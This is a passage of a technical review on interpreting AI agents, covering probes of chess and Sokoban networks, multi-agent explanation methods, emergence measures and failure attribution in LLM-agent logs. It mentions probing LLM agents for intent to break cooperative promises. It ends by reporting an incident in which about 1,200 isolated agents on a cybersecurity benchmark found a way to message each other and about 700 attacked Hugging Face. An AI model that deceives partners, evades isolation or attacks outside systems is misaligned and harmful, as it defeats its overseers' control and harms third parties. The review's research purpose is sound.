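*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network play the other, so it evidently evaluates more than one line. But the mechanism varied a lot between types of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise.

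A network may compute a good plan but not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to get a move from each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

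The later layers favoured safer moves, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. When the researchers changed the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the correct solution.

The evidence for this cause is good but doesn't single it out. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it may encourage bold moves whether or not the network has already found them. The change also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Whatever the cause, finding the right plan in the activations was not enough to predict the move.

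### Signs of success in a language-model agent

A language-model agent doesn't have a board on which its plan could be drawn. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at whether the activations show that a task is going well, which is less detailed information than a plan. In one of their examples, an agent has to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It first searches the right places, but then acts as if the paper were in a drawer that doesn't exist. The final failure doesn't show at which step the run went wrong.

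Their method first gives each step a score. From step t, the agent continues the task N times, and the score is the average final reward:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e^{(i)})$$

Here τₜ is the run so far and e⁽ⁱ⁾ is one sampled continuation. If the agent succeeds in six out of ten continuations, and success is worth 1, the score is 0.6.

The next task is to decide which scores count as success or failure. *Conformal prediction* does this by comparing a new score with a calibration set of successful and failing steps. It computes two numbers:

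$$p_s = \frac{\#\{\text{successful steps with score} \le r_t\} + 1}{n_s + 1}, \qquad p_f = \frac{\#\{\text{failing steps with score} \ge r_t\} + 1}{n_f + 1}$$

where nₛ and n_f are the numbers of successful and failing steps in the set. A low pₛ means that the score would be unusually low for a successful step, and a low p_f means that it would be unusually high for a failing one. The method labels a step a success if pₛ is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and a failure if the reverse is true. Otherwise the step gets no label.

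Suppose the calibration set has 19 successful steps and 19 failing steps. Four successful steps scored 0.6 or less, and no failing step scored 0.6 or more. Then pₛ is 5/20 = 0.25 and p_f is 1/20 = 0.05, so our step with a score of 0.6 counts as a success.

The method is guaranteed to label at most 10 per cent of successful steps "failure" and at most 10 per cent of failing steps "success". The guarantee assumes that the calibration steps and the new steps are independent draws from the same distribution, which may not be true for new kinds of task. It also doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the steps labelled "failure" are failures. If 900 of 1,000 steps are successful, the method could wrongly label 90 of them "failure". If it also correctly labels 90 of the 100 failing steps, half of its "failure" labels are wrong.

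The guarantee covers only the labels, not the probes, which Kaur and colleagues trained separately for each layer and time step of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, the probes were 83 to 100 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50 to 100 per cent accurate on new ones. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, they were 60 to 95 per cent accurate.

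Each percentage seems to be based on few labelled steps, since 91 per cent, for example, could be 10 out of 11. Some results are also inconsistent. For one probe, the paper reports 100 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.67, although a perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1.

Another concern is that the probes did best at the second step, when the agent had hardly begun. They may have been recognising tasks the agent usually fails rather than a mistake in progress. Comparing them with a classifier that reads only the task description would help settle this.

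Finally, the researchers computed a direction from successful and failing runs and used it to shift the activations towards "success" once, at the third step. This raised accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1 per cent. They call this competitive with more resource-intensive methods, which gained 2.8 to 6.8 per cent. However, with only a few hundred test tasks, a gain this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the agent uses the direction to choose its actions.

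### Larger networks and unexpected concepts

The explanations become less detailed as the networks grow. In the Sokoban agent, which has 1.29 million parameters, researchers can follow a path from one kernel to the next. In Leela, they can identify important squares and a few attention heads, and in the Llama agent they have only a general direction for success. Size is only part of the reason, since researchers can also use the boards in Sokoban and chess to decide where to look. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) applies linear probes to a large vision-language-action policy for robot tasks, which have no such grid.

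A probe can also find only what someone has thought to label. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the Sokoban agent would store moves square by square. If they had tested only for a plan covering the whole board, they might have missed the agent's plan. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. Inspecting every channel partly avoids this problem, but it left 21 of the Sokoban agent's 96 channels unlabelled.

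### Networks that model other agents

Few studies have looked inside the networks of several interacting agents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call such work "anecdotal" and propose ways to extend it. Researchers could use probes to track when each agent acquires a skill during training, compare activations to find agents that play similar roles, or try to make a swarm more cooperative by changing its members' activations. Poupart et al. also warn that explanations from trained networks often have little predictive power.

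Several experiments have since tested whether one agent's activations contain information about another. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) probes the memory of agents playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked for information about their partner's speed and competence. It compares these agents with others that had no memory, trained with only one partner, or couldn't influence their partners. These comparisons can help show which conditions lead an agent to model its partner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for the car's own plan and for predictions about the vehicles around it.

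*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examines language-model agents that make promises to each other in a repeated game. It compares its probes with a classifier that is given the facts in the prompt, such as the agent's assigned persona and how often each player has broken cooperation. This baseline is sensible because a probe might only be recovering information that is already in the prompt.

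The paper reports that an agent's activations reflect whether it intends to break a cooperative promise. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the confidence interval was wide, from 0.36 to 0.65, and this kind of classifier could miss much that a careful reader would notice.

Another approach is to build readable concepts into the agents. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed agents for StarCraft and other cooperative games that calculate their action-values from a small set of learned concepts. Training also requires the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and the overall state of the game. But the network learns the concepts without human labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. The weight of each concept also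 depends on the concepts of all the other agents, so one agent's concepts can't fully explain its choice.

Interventions are also harder with several agents. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing one agent's action also changes the history on which later decisions depend. Suppose a researcher alters the first corridor robot's activations so that it responds as if the second robot were loaded. The first robot may back up and the second may then advance, so both receive different observations than they would have without the intervention. Checking only the first robot's next move would miss most of the effect, so the researcher has to let both robots continue.

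## Explaining behaviour that arises between agents

Even a complete account of every agent's policy can leave a group's behaviour unexplained. Suppose two identical robots sometimes meet head-on in the narrow corridor, where one has to back up to let the other pass. Both follow the same policy:

- At the first meeting, back up or push forward with equal probability.
- If both robots made the same choice, choose again at random.
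- If they made different choices, repeat the successful choice at every later meeting.

Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the robots need two attempts on average, and the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 1 in 1,000. After the first success, the same robot always gives way. The two policies are identical and neither contains a rule about who yields, though an observer might mistakenly conclude that this robot is built to be more cautious. Either robot would learn to back up if its partner always pushed forward, and to push forward if its partner always backed up. An explanation of the custom therefore has to mention both robots and the history of their meetings.

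This calculation shows that the two policies together determine how such customs form. But it was easy only because there are two robots with three short rules. When the policies are neural networks, researchers usually have to find the pattern by watching the group.

In the best-known example, a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps first. Nobody had rewarded the agents for using objects. A description of the hiders' final policy would include locking the ramps, but not that they learned to do this because the seekers had been using ramps to climb in.

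### Why a team doesn't follow another plan

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer questions about why a team doesn't do its tasks in a different order or with different members. In their main example, three rescue robots follow this plan:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot I | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| Robot II | Fire | Obstacle | – |
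| Robot III | Fire | – | Victim |

A user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which robot I would rescue the victim alone and robots II and III would fight the fire. The method works as follows:

1. Turn recorded runs of the joint policy into a graph. Each state in the graph records only which robots have completed which tasks, so three robots and three tasks give nine yes-or-no facts. The arrows show how often the team moved from one state to another.
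2. Write the user's plan as a formula in temporal logic, where F means "eventually":

$$P_{>0}\big[F(\text{obstacle}_{\text{I,II}} \land F(\text{victim}_{\text{I}} \land F\,\text{fire}_{\text{II,III}}))\big]$$

3. Search the graph for a path that satisfies the formula with a probability above zero. If there is one, the plan is feasible.
4. If there isn't, run the policy again from the states that match most of the plan, starting with those that have the fewest recordings. Add the new runs to the graph and search again.
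5. If the search still fails, find the first task that goes wrong. Compare the states in which the team has completed this task with all the others, and compute the shortest combination of facts that separates them. A template turns this combination into a sentence.
6. Correct the plan accordingly and repeat until it is feasible.

In the example, removing the obstacle is the first task to fail. Whenever robots I and II had removed it, robots II and III had already fought the fire, so the first explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle. The method moves the fire to the front of the plan. The rescue fails next, and the second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. Adding robot III makes the plan feasible, and it now matches the plan the robots were following.

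The word "must" could mislead the user. The fire might physically block the way to the obstacle, or the robots might simply have learned to fight fires first. Both would produce the same graph and explanation. A user who wants a different order needs to know which is true, and would have to make the robots start with the obstacle to find out.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. These are the largest teams or task sets from each:

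| Environment | Agents | Tasks | States in graph | Time, feasible plan | Time, infeasible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Foraging | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Nine agents and five tasks give 45 yes-or-no facts, which could combine in about 35 trillion ways. The graph contained only 132 states because trained agents tend to repeat the same routes. The method's speed therefore depends on the team behaving predictably, and it could take far longer to run on an erratic team of the same size.

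Boggess and colleagues prove that the method gives correct answers, but the proof relies on a graph built from samples. They acknowledge that an "infeasible" verdict holds only with high probability, provided there are enough extra runs. Their experiments used ten extra runs of up to 50 steps. If the team would follow the user's plan in 5 per cent of runs from a suitable state, ten runs from that state would miss the plan about 60 per cent of the time.

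The "feasible" verdict also seems less certain than the proof suggests. Suppose the robots complete their tasks in the order A, B, C, D in some runs and B, A, C, E in others. After C, the same robots have completed the same tasks in both cases, so the graph merges the two situations. It then contains the path A, B, C, E, although no run followed it. According to the proof, the policy produced every arrow, but this doesn't guarantee that it could produce the whole path. The corridor graph that merged empty and loaded states had the same fault.

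### Robots without a shared clock

The 2023 method assumes the team has one joint policy. When each robot acts on its own observations without a common clock, the robots' logs may not show whether one finished its task before another. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) therefore combines the separate logs into a *Hasse diagram*, a graph that shows only the order that is certain.

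For the rescue robots, the logs are:

- Robot I: obstacle, victim
- Robot II: fire, obstacle
- Robot III: fire, victim

The algorithm draws one node per task and an arrow for each pair of consecutive tasks in a log. It then deletes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary, here the one from fire to victim, which leaves fire → obstacle → victim. None of the three logs contains all the tasks, but together they determine the whole order. If a fourth robot delivered supplies on its own, no arrow would connect that task to the others, because it could have happened at any point.

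Answers to users' questions keep this distinction. If someone asks when robots I and III rescue the victim, the answer is that the team must already have fought the fire and removed the obstacle, and *may* also need to have delivered the supplies. The "may" reflects missing information about the order and isn't evidence that the supplies matter.

For nine robots and seven tasks, the Hasse diagrams had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows on average, compared with 534 nodes and 525 arrows for an older method applied to each robot separately. However, each Hasse diagram covers one episode, while the older method's graphs covered 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so a user would have to read about 800 nodes to see everything the team did. In the warehouse, where four robots worked on 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which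 may be accurate but gives an operator very little to act on.

### Policies built around named concepts

Task logs don't show what information each agent used. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, made this easier to test by training agents with *concept bottleneck policies*. These policies first estimate facts that the designer has named, such as a teammate's position and orientation, and then choose an action based on those estimates. In Grupen's experiments, these agents performed about as well as agents with ordinary networks.

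A researcher can overwrite one of the estimates and see how this affects the whole team. For example, they could replace a corridor robot's estimate of the other robot's position. If the two robots still deliver as many parcels, the first robot was probably not using that estimate.

In cooperative games, these interventions distinguished teams that had learned to coordinate from teams whose members acted independently. In one coordinated pair, both agents relied heavily on which way the other was facing. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself also showed how little it contributed, since this barely affects the team's performance if the agent was doing hardly anything.

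The method also identified roles that nobody had assigned. In a capture-the-flag game, one red agent did worse only when Grupen altered its estimates of its own team's flag and of the opponent attacking that flag, so its role was to defend. Its teammate, whose role was to attack, depended on estimates of both opponents and both flags.

A fall in reward shows that an agent uses information about its teammate, but not what it uses the information for. A robot in a corridor may need the other robot's position only to avoid bumping into it, which few people would call coordination. The overwritten estimates may also form a combination that never occurs in the game, as can happen with other altered inputs. As with probes, the researcher can test only the concepts that someone thought to name.

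### Herding without a reward for herding

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey. A predator gained 1 point for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1 point. Moving carried a small penalty, and so did touching a wall in the version that had walls. Nothing rewarded the prey for staying together, but they formed herds.

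To examine what influenced each prey's movements, the researchers first applied SHAP, the software package for Shapley attributions, to the observations of 50 prey over 500 steps. The nearest predator's position had the most influence on how a prey turned, while acceleration depended very little on anything the prey observed. The scores for the horizontal and vertical parts of the predator's position differed even though the simulated world has no preferred direction, so it was sensible not to rely on SHAP alone.

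They then retrained the prey without some of the inputs. The prey still moved as a group without their neighbours' orientation, but lost all coordination without relative positions. This shows what prey need in order to learn to herd, which may differ from what the original prey used, because retraining produces a new policy. In a separate test, they avoided this problem by fixing the prey's acceleration at its maximum without retraining. The prey still formed compact groups, so herding doesn't depend on controlling speed.

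Mi and colleagues introduced the *Agent Response Map* to connect these individual responses to the herd. They freeze the scene at one moment and place a virtual prey, which the other agents can't detect, at each point in turn. The policy receives the observation from that point, and the map shows how sharply the virtual prey would turn there.

The maps changed abruptly along the *Voronoi boundary*, the set of points equally far from their two nearest predators. The rate of change was about 40 there and below 5 elsewhere. Real prey moved to this boundary and followed it when the predators moved. Their average distance from it settled at about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for prey in three standard flocking models with hand-written rules. After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned to it, while prey in the other models went further away.

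A simple case shows how this could produce a herd. Two predators are on a line at positions 0 and 10. A prey at 3 flees right until it passes 5, where the other predator becomes the nearer one and the prey turns back. A prey at 8 flees left and turns back after passing the same point. Both end up near 5, and therefore near each other, without either responding to the other. Mi and colleagues call the boundary the prey's "desired" target, but prey that simply avoided the nearest predator would end up in the same place without representing the boundary.

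The boundary can't explain everything the prey did, because they also moved in the same direction when there were no predators and therefore no boundary. The map shows how one agent responds while everything else stands still, so it omits how prey react to each other's reactions.

In a second task, robots had to fill a target shape. The maps showed that the estimated value was highest in the empty centre of the shape at first, and that this peak moved towards the edge as the centre filled up. This is less surprising, because the robots earned a reward only when they were inside the shape, avoided collisions and stayed near the middle of the empty space around them.

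### Dividing credit among the members

Users may also want to know how much each agent contributes to the team's reward. Poupart and colleagues note that researchers have widely used Shapley values for this, with the agents as players. A subgroup's payoff is the reward it earns without the other agents.

Suppose each of the three rescue robots' tasks is worth 10 points and can only be done by the pair, and in the order, given in the plan. Robots II and III can fight the fire without robot I and earn 10 points. No other pair can earn anything, because the fire blocks the obstacle and the obstacle blocks the victim. All three together earn 30. The Shapley values are then about 6.7 for robot I and 11.7 for each of the others.

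Every robot takes part in two tasks, but robot I gets much less credit because the team can earn something without it. The scores would change if an idle or randomly acting robot replaced the absent one, as in *MACIE*. The scores also describe the team's average performance. Boggess and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Heuillet and colleagues (2022) for this, because it rates each agent's contribution in general and can't answer a user's question about a specific plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide a counterfactual effect in a single episode, but their method needs far more assumptions.

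Computing exact values again requires separate runs for every subgroup, so Poupart and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as passing credit backwards through the agents' networks.

Reducing the computation wouldn't fix a more basic limitation, which is that the scores can be the same whether agents depend on each other completely or not at all. If two robots can each earn 10 points alone, each gets a score of 10. If they can earn nothing alone but 20 together, each also gets 10.

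### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to tell such cases apart. They start from *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If two agents X₁ and X₂ carry information about an outcome Y, it divides into four parts:

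$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Information can be available from either of two agents (*redundant*), from only one of them (*unique*), or only from both together (*synergistic*). Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

For example, while the two corridor robots both choose at random, knowing one robot's choice doesn't help predict whether they get past each other. Knowing both choices is enough to tell, so the pair has one bit of synergy.

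Mutual information gives only three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. A common one takes the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions. Other definitions rest on requirements that contradict each other. The number of parts also grows so quickly that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents.

The corridor example also shows that synergy differs from coordination. The robots have one bit of synergy while they are still guessing. Once the same robot always gives way, nothing varies and every component of the information drops to zero. Comparing many pairs of robots would bring back some variation, but each robot's choice would then reveal its partner's, which counts as redundancy. By this criterion, the custom is no longer emergent once it is established. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that results depend on the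 choice of parts, outcome, time scale and redundancy measure, so anyone claiming that a group is emergent needs to specify all four.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 304, ten agents that all propose the same number will swing between totals of 300 and 310, so they have to behave differently from each other to succeed.

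Each of three conditions had 200 groups of agents. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they got a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of the tests asks whether the group's current error V predicts its next error better than the individual guesses X₁ to Xₙ do:

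$$S = I(V_t;\, V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1})$$

A positive score suggests synergy. But the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that has it, so a group with synergy can still get a negative score.

After corrections for small samples, the scores were above zero in all three conditions. This evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the test at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. A second test, on pairs of agents, also found synergy in every condition.

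In the first two conditions, three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error no better than chance. In the third, they predicted it clearly better than chance, though the best pair among the three did about as well as all three. Riedl concludes that the added instruction turned a collection of individuals into a stable group.

However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the more coordinated groups were not clearly better at the task. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs both a common aim and different roles, but the evidence comes from one artificial game. The agents could affect each other only through the shared feedback, so the game is a poor guide to teams whose members talk to each other.

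### Sending a message and being influenced by it

When agents can send messages, meaningful messages do not by themselves show that the agents are communicating, because the receiver may ignore them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes what the receiver does. The paper shows that positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

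Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions. The rewards changed randomly every round, and both agents could see them. The agents exchanged messages before acting. One agent learned to send messages that clearly indicated its next action, which looks like an attempt to coordinate.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. They measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own next action:

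| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Signalling was just as strong when no message could get through, so usefulness to the receiver can't be the cause. The agents used the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers learned to separate situations by the best action, so the messages also differed between those situations, as a side effect. When the agents used separate networks for actions and messages, signalling almost disappeared.

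Lowe and colleagues measure listening by changing the message and computing how much the receiver's action probabilities shift, which they call the *causal influence of communication*. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of games with two actions and in nearly all games with eight. The receiver could predict the sender's action about as well from the rewards alone, so it had little to gain from using the message.

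A simpler measure of listening, *instantaneous coordination*, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, averaged over all games. It can miss real listening. Suppose an agent always announces its action truthfully and its partner always makes the best reply. The best reply also depends on that round's rewards, so over many rounds each message is followed by every reply equally often, and the measure is zero. This is another case of synergy, because the message and the rewards determine the reply only in combination.

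The same kind of measure can indicate influence where there is none. Grupen used it on agents that had no message channel and could signal only through their positions. Three pursuers chased a faster evader. The trained team could catch it while moving at half its speed, but teams using other strategies failed at 80 per cent of its speed or less. The measure reached 0.375 bits per step for the trained pursuers and at most 0.15 for the others. But all the pursuers react to the same evader, so their movements can be related even if they ignore each other. The measure rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates, an effect Grupen calls "phantom coordination". Moving one pursuer and watching whether the others respond would be a more direct test.

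Researchers disagree about what counts as listening. Under Lowe and colleagues' definition, an agent listens if at least one message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a weak demand and adds stricter versions. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts even an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. Changing the message and watching the receiver's actions would not detect that kind of listening, so a researcher would have to look for it in the receiver's activations.

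## Evidence from the logs of language-model agents

Agents built from language models usually write to each other in ordinary language, so people can read their messages. A run leaves a *log* of every message, action and tool result, and often of the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. But the log of a failed run may contain a hundred steps by five agents and several mistakes, most of them harmless. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent, at which step, made the run fail. Chaduvula and colleagues used a rubric that identifies the kinds of mistake in a run, but not the step that made it fail.

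### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and call the resulting run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is *decisive* if

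$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

For example, a user asks when a museum opens on Mondays. At step 2, a planning agent misspells the museum's name, but the search engine corrects it. At step 5, a browsing agent reads the opening hours of the wrong branch, and at step 8 a writing agent copies them into the answer. Correcting either step 5 or step 8 would make the answer right, but step 5 comes first, so the browsing agent is responsible.

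The definition gives this sensible answer only if the agents carry on as they normally would after the correction. Zhang and colleagues instead correct the later actions too. If every action after step 2 is correct, the mistake at step 5 disappears along with the misspelling, and the harmless misspelling becomes the earliest decisive error. Letting the agents continue on their own avoids this problem but makes the outcome depend on chance. A corrected run might succeed six times in ten, and the definition does not cover mistakes that are only partly decisive.

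Responsibility can also be hard to divide between two agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of a task whose answer had to be within a five-minute walk. This restriction was lost somewhere between the coordinating agent at step 14 and the browsing agent at step 16, and either agent could have prevented the failure that became visible at step 19.

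### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called *Who&When*. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents, with logs of 5 to 130 steps. The questions came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two sets of practical questions that often require searching the web.

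Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because they had to visit the same websites as the agents to check whether the missing information was there. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. They based the labels on reading the logs and did not test them by correcting a step and running the system again. They also had to pick out the most serious mistakes, which may not be the earliest decisive ones. Agreement with the labels therefore shows that a method matches expert judgement, which is useful but does not establish that the method finds causes.

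The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of logs in which it agreed with the experts, averaged over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

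| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

The paper's summary gives the best accuracy as 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, but no single method reached both. The first figure comes from reading the whole log and the second from reading one step at a time, each averaged over both kinds of system. Random guessing would find the step 11.6 per cent of the time on the same average, so 14.2 per cent is hardly better than chance.

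Access to the correct answer makes a large difference in some cases. When GPT-4o read the generated teams' logs one step at a time, it found 25.5 per cent of the decisive steps with the answer and 15.3 per cent without it, which is below chance. Developers testing a system on known questions have the answers, but someone investigating a failure in everyday use often does not.

Every method does worse on longer logs, and accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to almost zero on the longest. This is partly because errors compound. A method that checks steps one at a time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct ones has only an 8 per cent chance of reaching step 50 without a false alarm. A method that repeatedly halves the log needs six correct decisions to find one step in 64, and if each decision is right 80 per cent of the time, all six are right only 26 per cent of the time.

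Developers may not need the exact step. On the Magentic-One logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled one 43 per cent of the time. But a window of five steps either side covers 11 steps, which is most of a short log, so part of the gain over exact matching is automatic. All three methods also correctly identified the browsing agent as most often at fault across all the logs. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods work better in aggregate than on individual logs, though a method that always named the browsing agent would also have got this right.

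These results are from early 2025. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently beat GPT-4o. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same logs.

### Better ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each Magentic-One log in full to name the agent responsible for the failure, then check that agent's steps one at a time. This two-stage search found 12.3 per cent of the decisive steps, compared with 7.9 per cent when GPT-4o checked every agent's steps, but it used almost nine times as much text as a single reading. There were fewer than 60 logs, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers.

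AgenTracer, from 2025, uses counterfactual replay to make training data. It corrects steps in failed runs, reruns the system to see which corrections lead to success, and trains a smaller language model on the results. The labels are based on observed outcomes, although a correction that works once may have worked by luck. Wang and colleagues object that generating the data and training the model take a lot of computation, and that the model may not work well on logs from unfamiliar systems.

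Their own method, CHIEF, requires neither reruns nor training. It uses a language model to turn the log into a graph and then works backwards through it:

1. Divide the run into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar questions as a guide.
2. Break each agent's part into what it observed, thought, did and got back, and record which later steps used which results.
3. Write a checklist for each subtask, with its goal, what it needs from earlier subtasks, the evidence to check and the conditions for success.
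4. Start from the last subtask and look for subtasks that fail their checklists, then for agents within them, then for steps.
5. Screen the suspected steps. If a step received correct inputs and still produced a wrong result, the error started there. If not, follow the data back to where it first went wrong.

The screening has rules for two common complications. When agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the agent carrying out the plan if the planner tries new approaches and still gets bad results. CHIEF also rules out an early error as the cause if a later step corrected it. Under this rule, the planner in the museum example would not be treated as responsible for the misspelling.

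In the screening that Wang and colleagues call "counterfactual attribution", CHIEF uses a language model to judge from the log whether an earlier mistake would explain a later one. CHIEF never reruns the system with the mistake corrected, so the judgement is a hypothesis that a developer who can rerun the system should test.

On Who&When, CHIEF named the labelled agent in 76.8 per cent of the logs from generated teams and 77.6 per cent of those from Magentic-One. It found the labelled step in 52.0 and 29.3 per cent, respectively. These accuracies are far above both chance and the 2025 results. The 29.3 per cent appears to be 17 of 58 logs, which gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 42 per cent.

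The correct answer could also have helped CHIEF indirectly, because CHIEF takes its worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the questions in Who&When. If CHIEF retrieved the solution to the question under investigation, that solution would have shown what the agents should have done, so a fair test has to exclude it.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no written reasoning. It represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers, and the agent that took the step as another list. A small recurrent network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, an attention layer compares every step with every other, and the model gives each step an error score. The step with the highest score is the suspected cause. On the generated teams' logs, this takes 0.61 seconds, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that has a language model write out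 its analysis.

StepFinder reports improvements of 4.76 per cent for generated teams and 10.35 per cent for Magentic-One over the strongest competing method in each case. Reading these figures as accuracies would make StepFinder look much worse than it is. They can't be added to CHIEF's scores because they are relative to the methods in StepFinder's own comparison.

StepFinder learns from labelled failures and adjusts each step's score according to its position in the log. If the decisive steps in a benchmark tend to come at similar points, a network can learn their usual positions without learning to recognise mistakes. Testing it on systems where the decisive steps come at different points would help to rule this out. Even a correct score only locates the mistake, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong.

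As of 2026, published methods can name the agent that experts blame in about three quarters of these logs. CHIEF finds the exact step in about half of the short logs and three in ten of the long ones. Developers can use these methods to decide where to start reading a log, but they still have to read it.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Who&When assumes that one agent made a mistake and that the others would have succeeded without it. In July 2026, by contrast, investigators of an incident at OpenAI had to explain how and why many agents had coordinated, with no single decisive step to find. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

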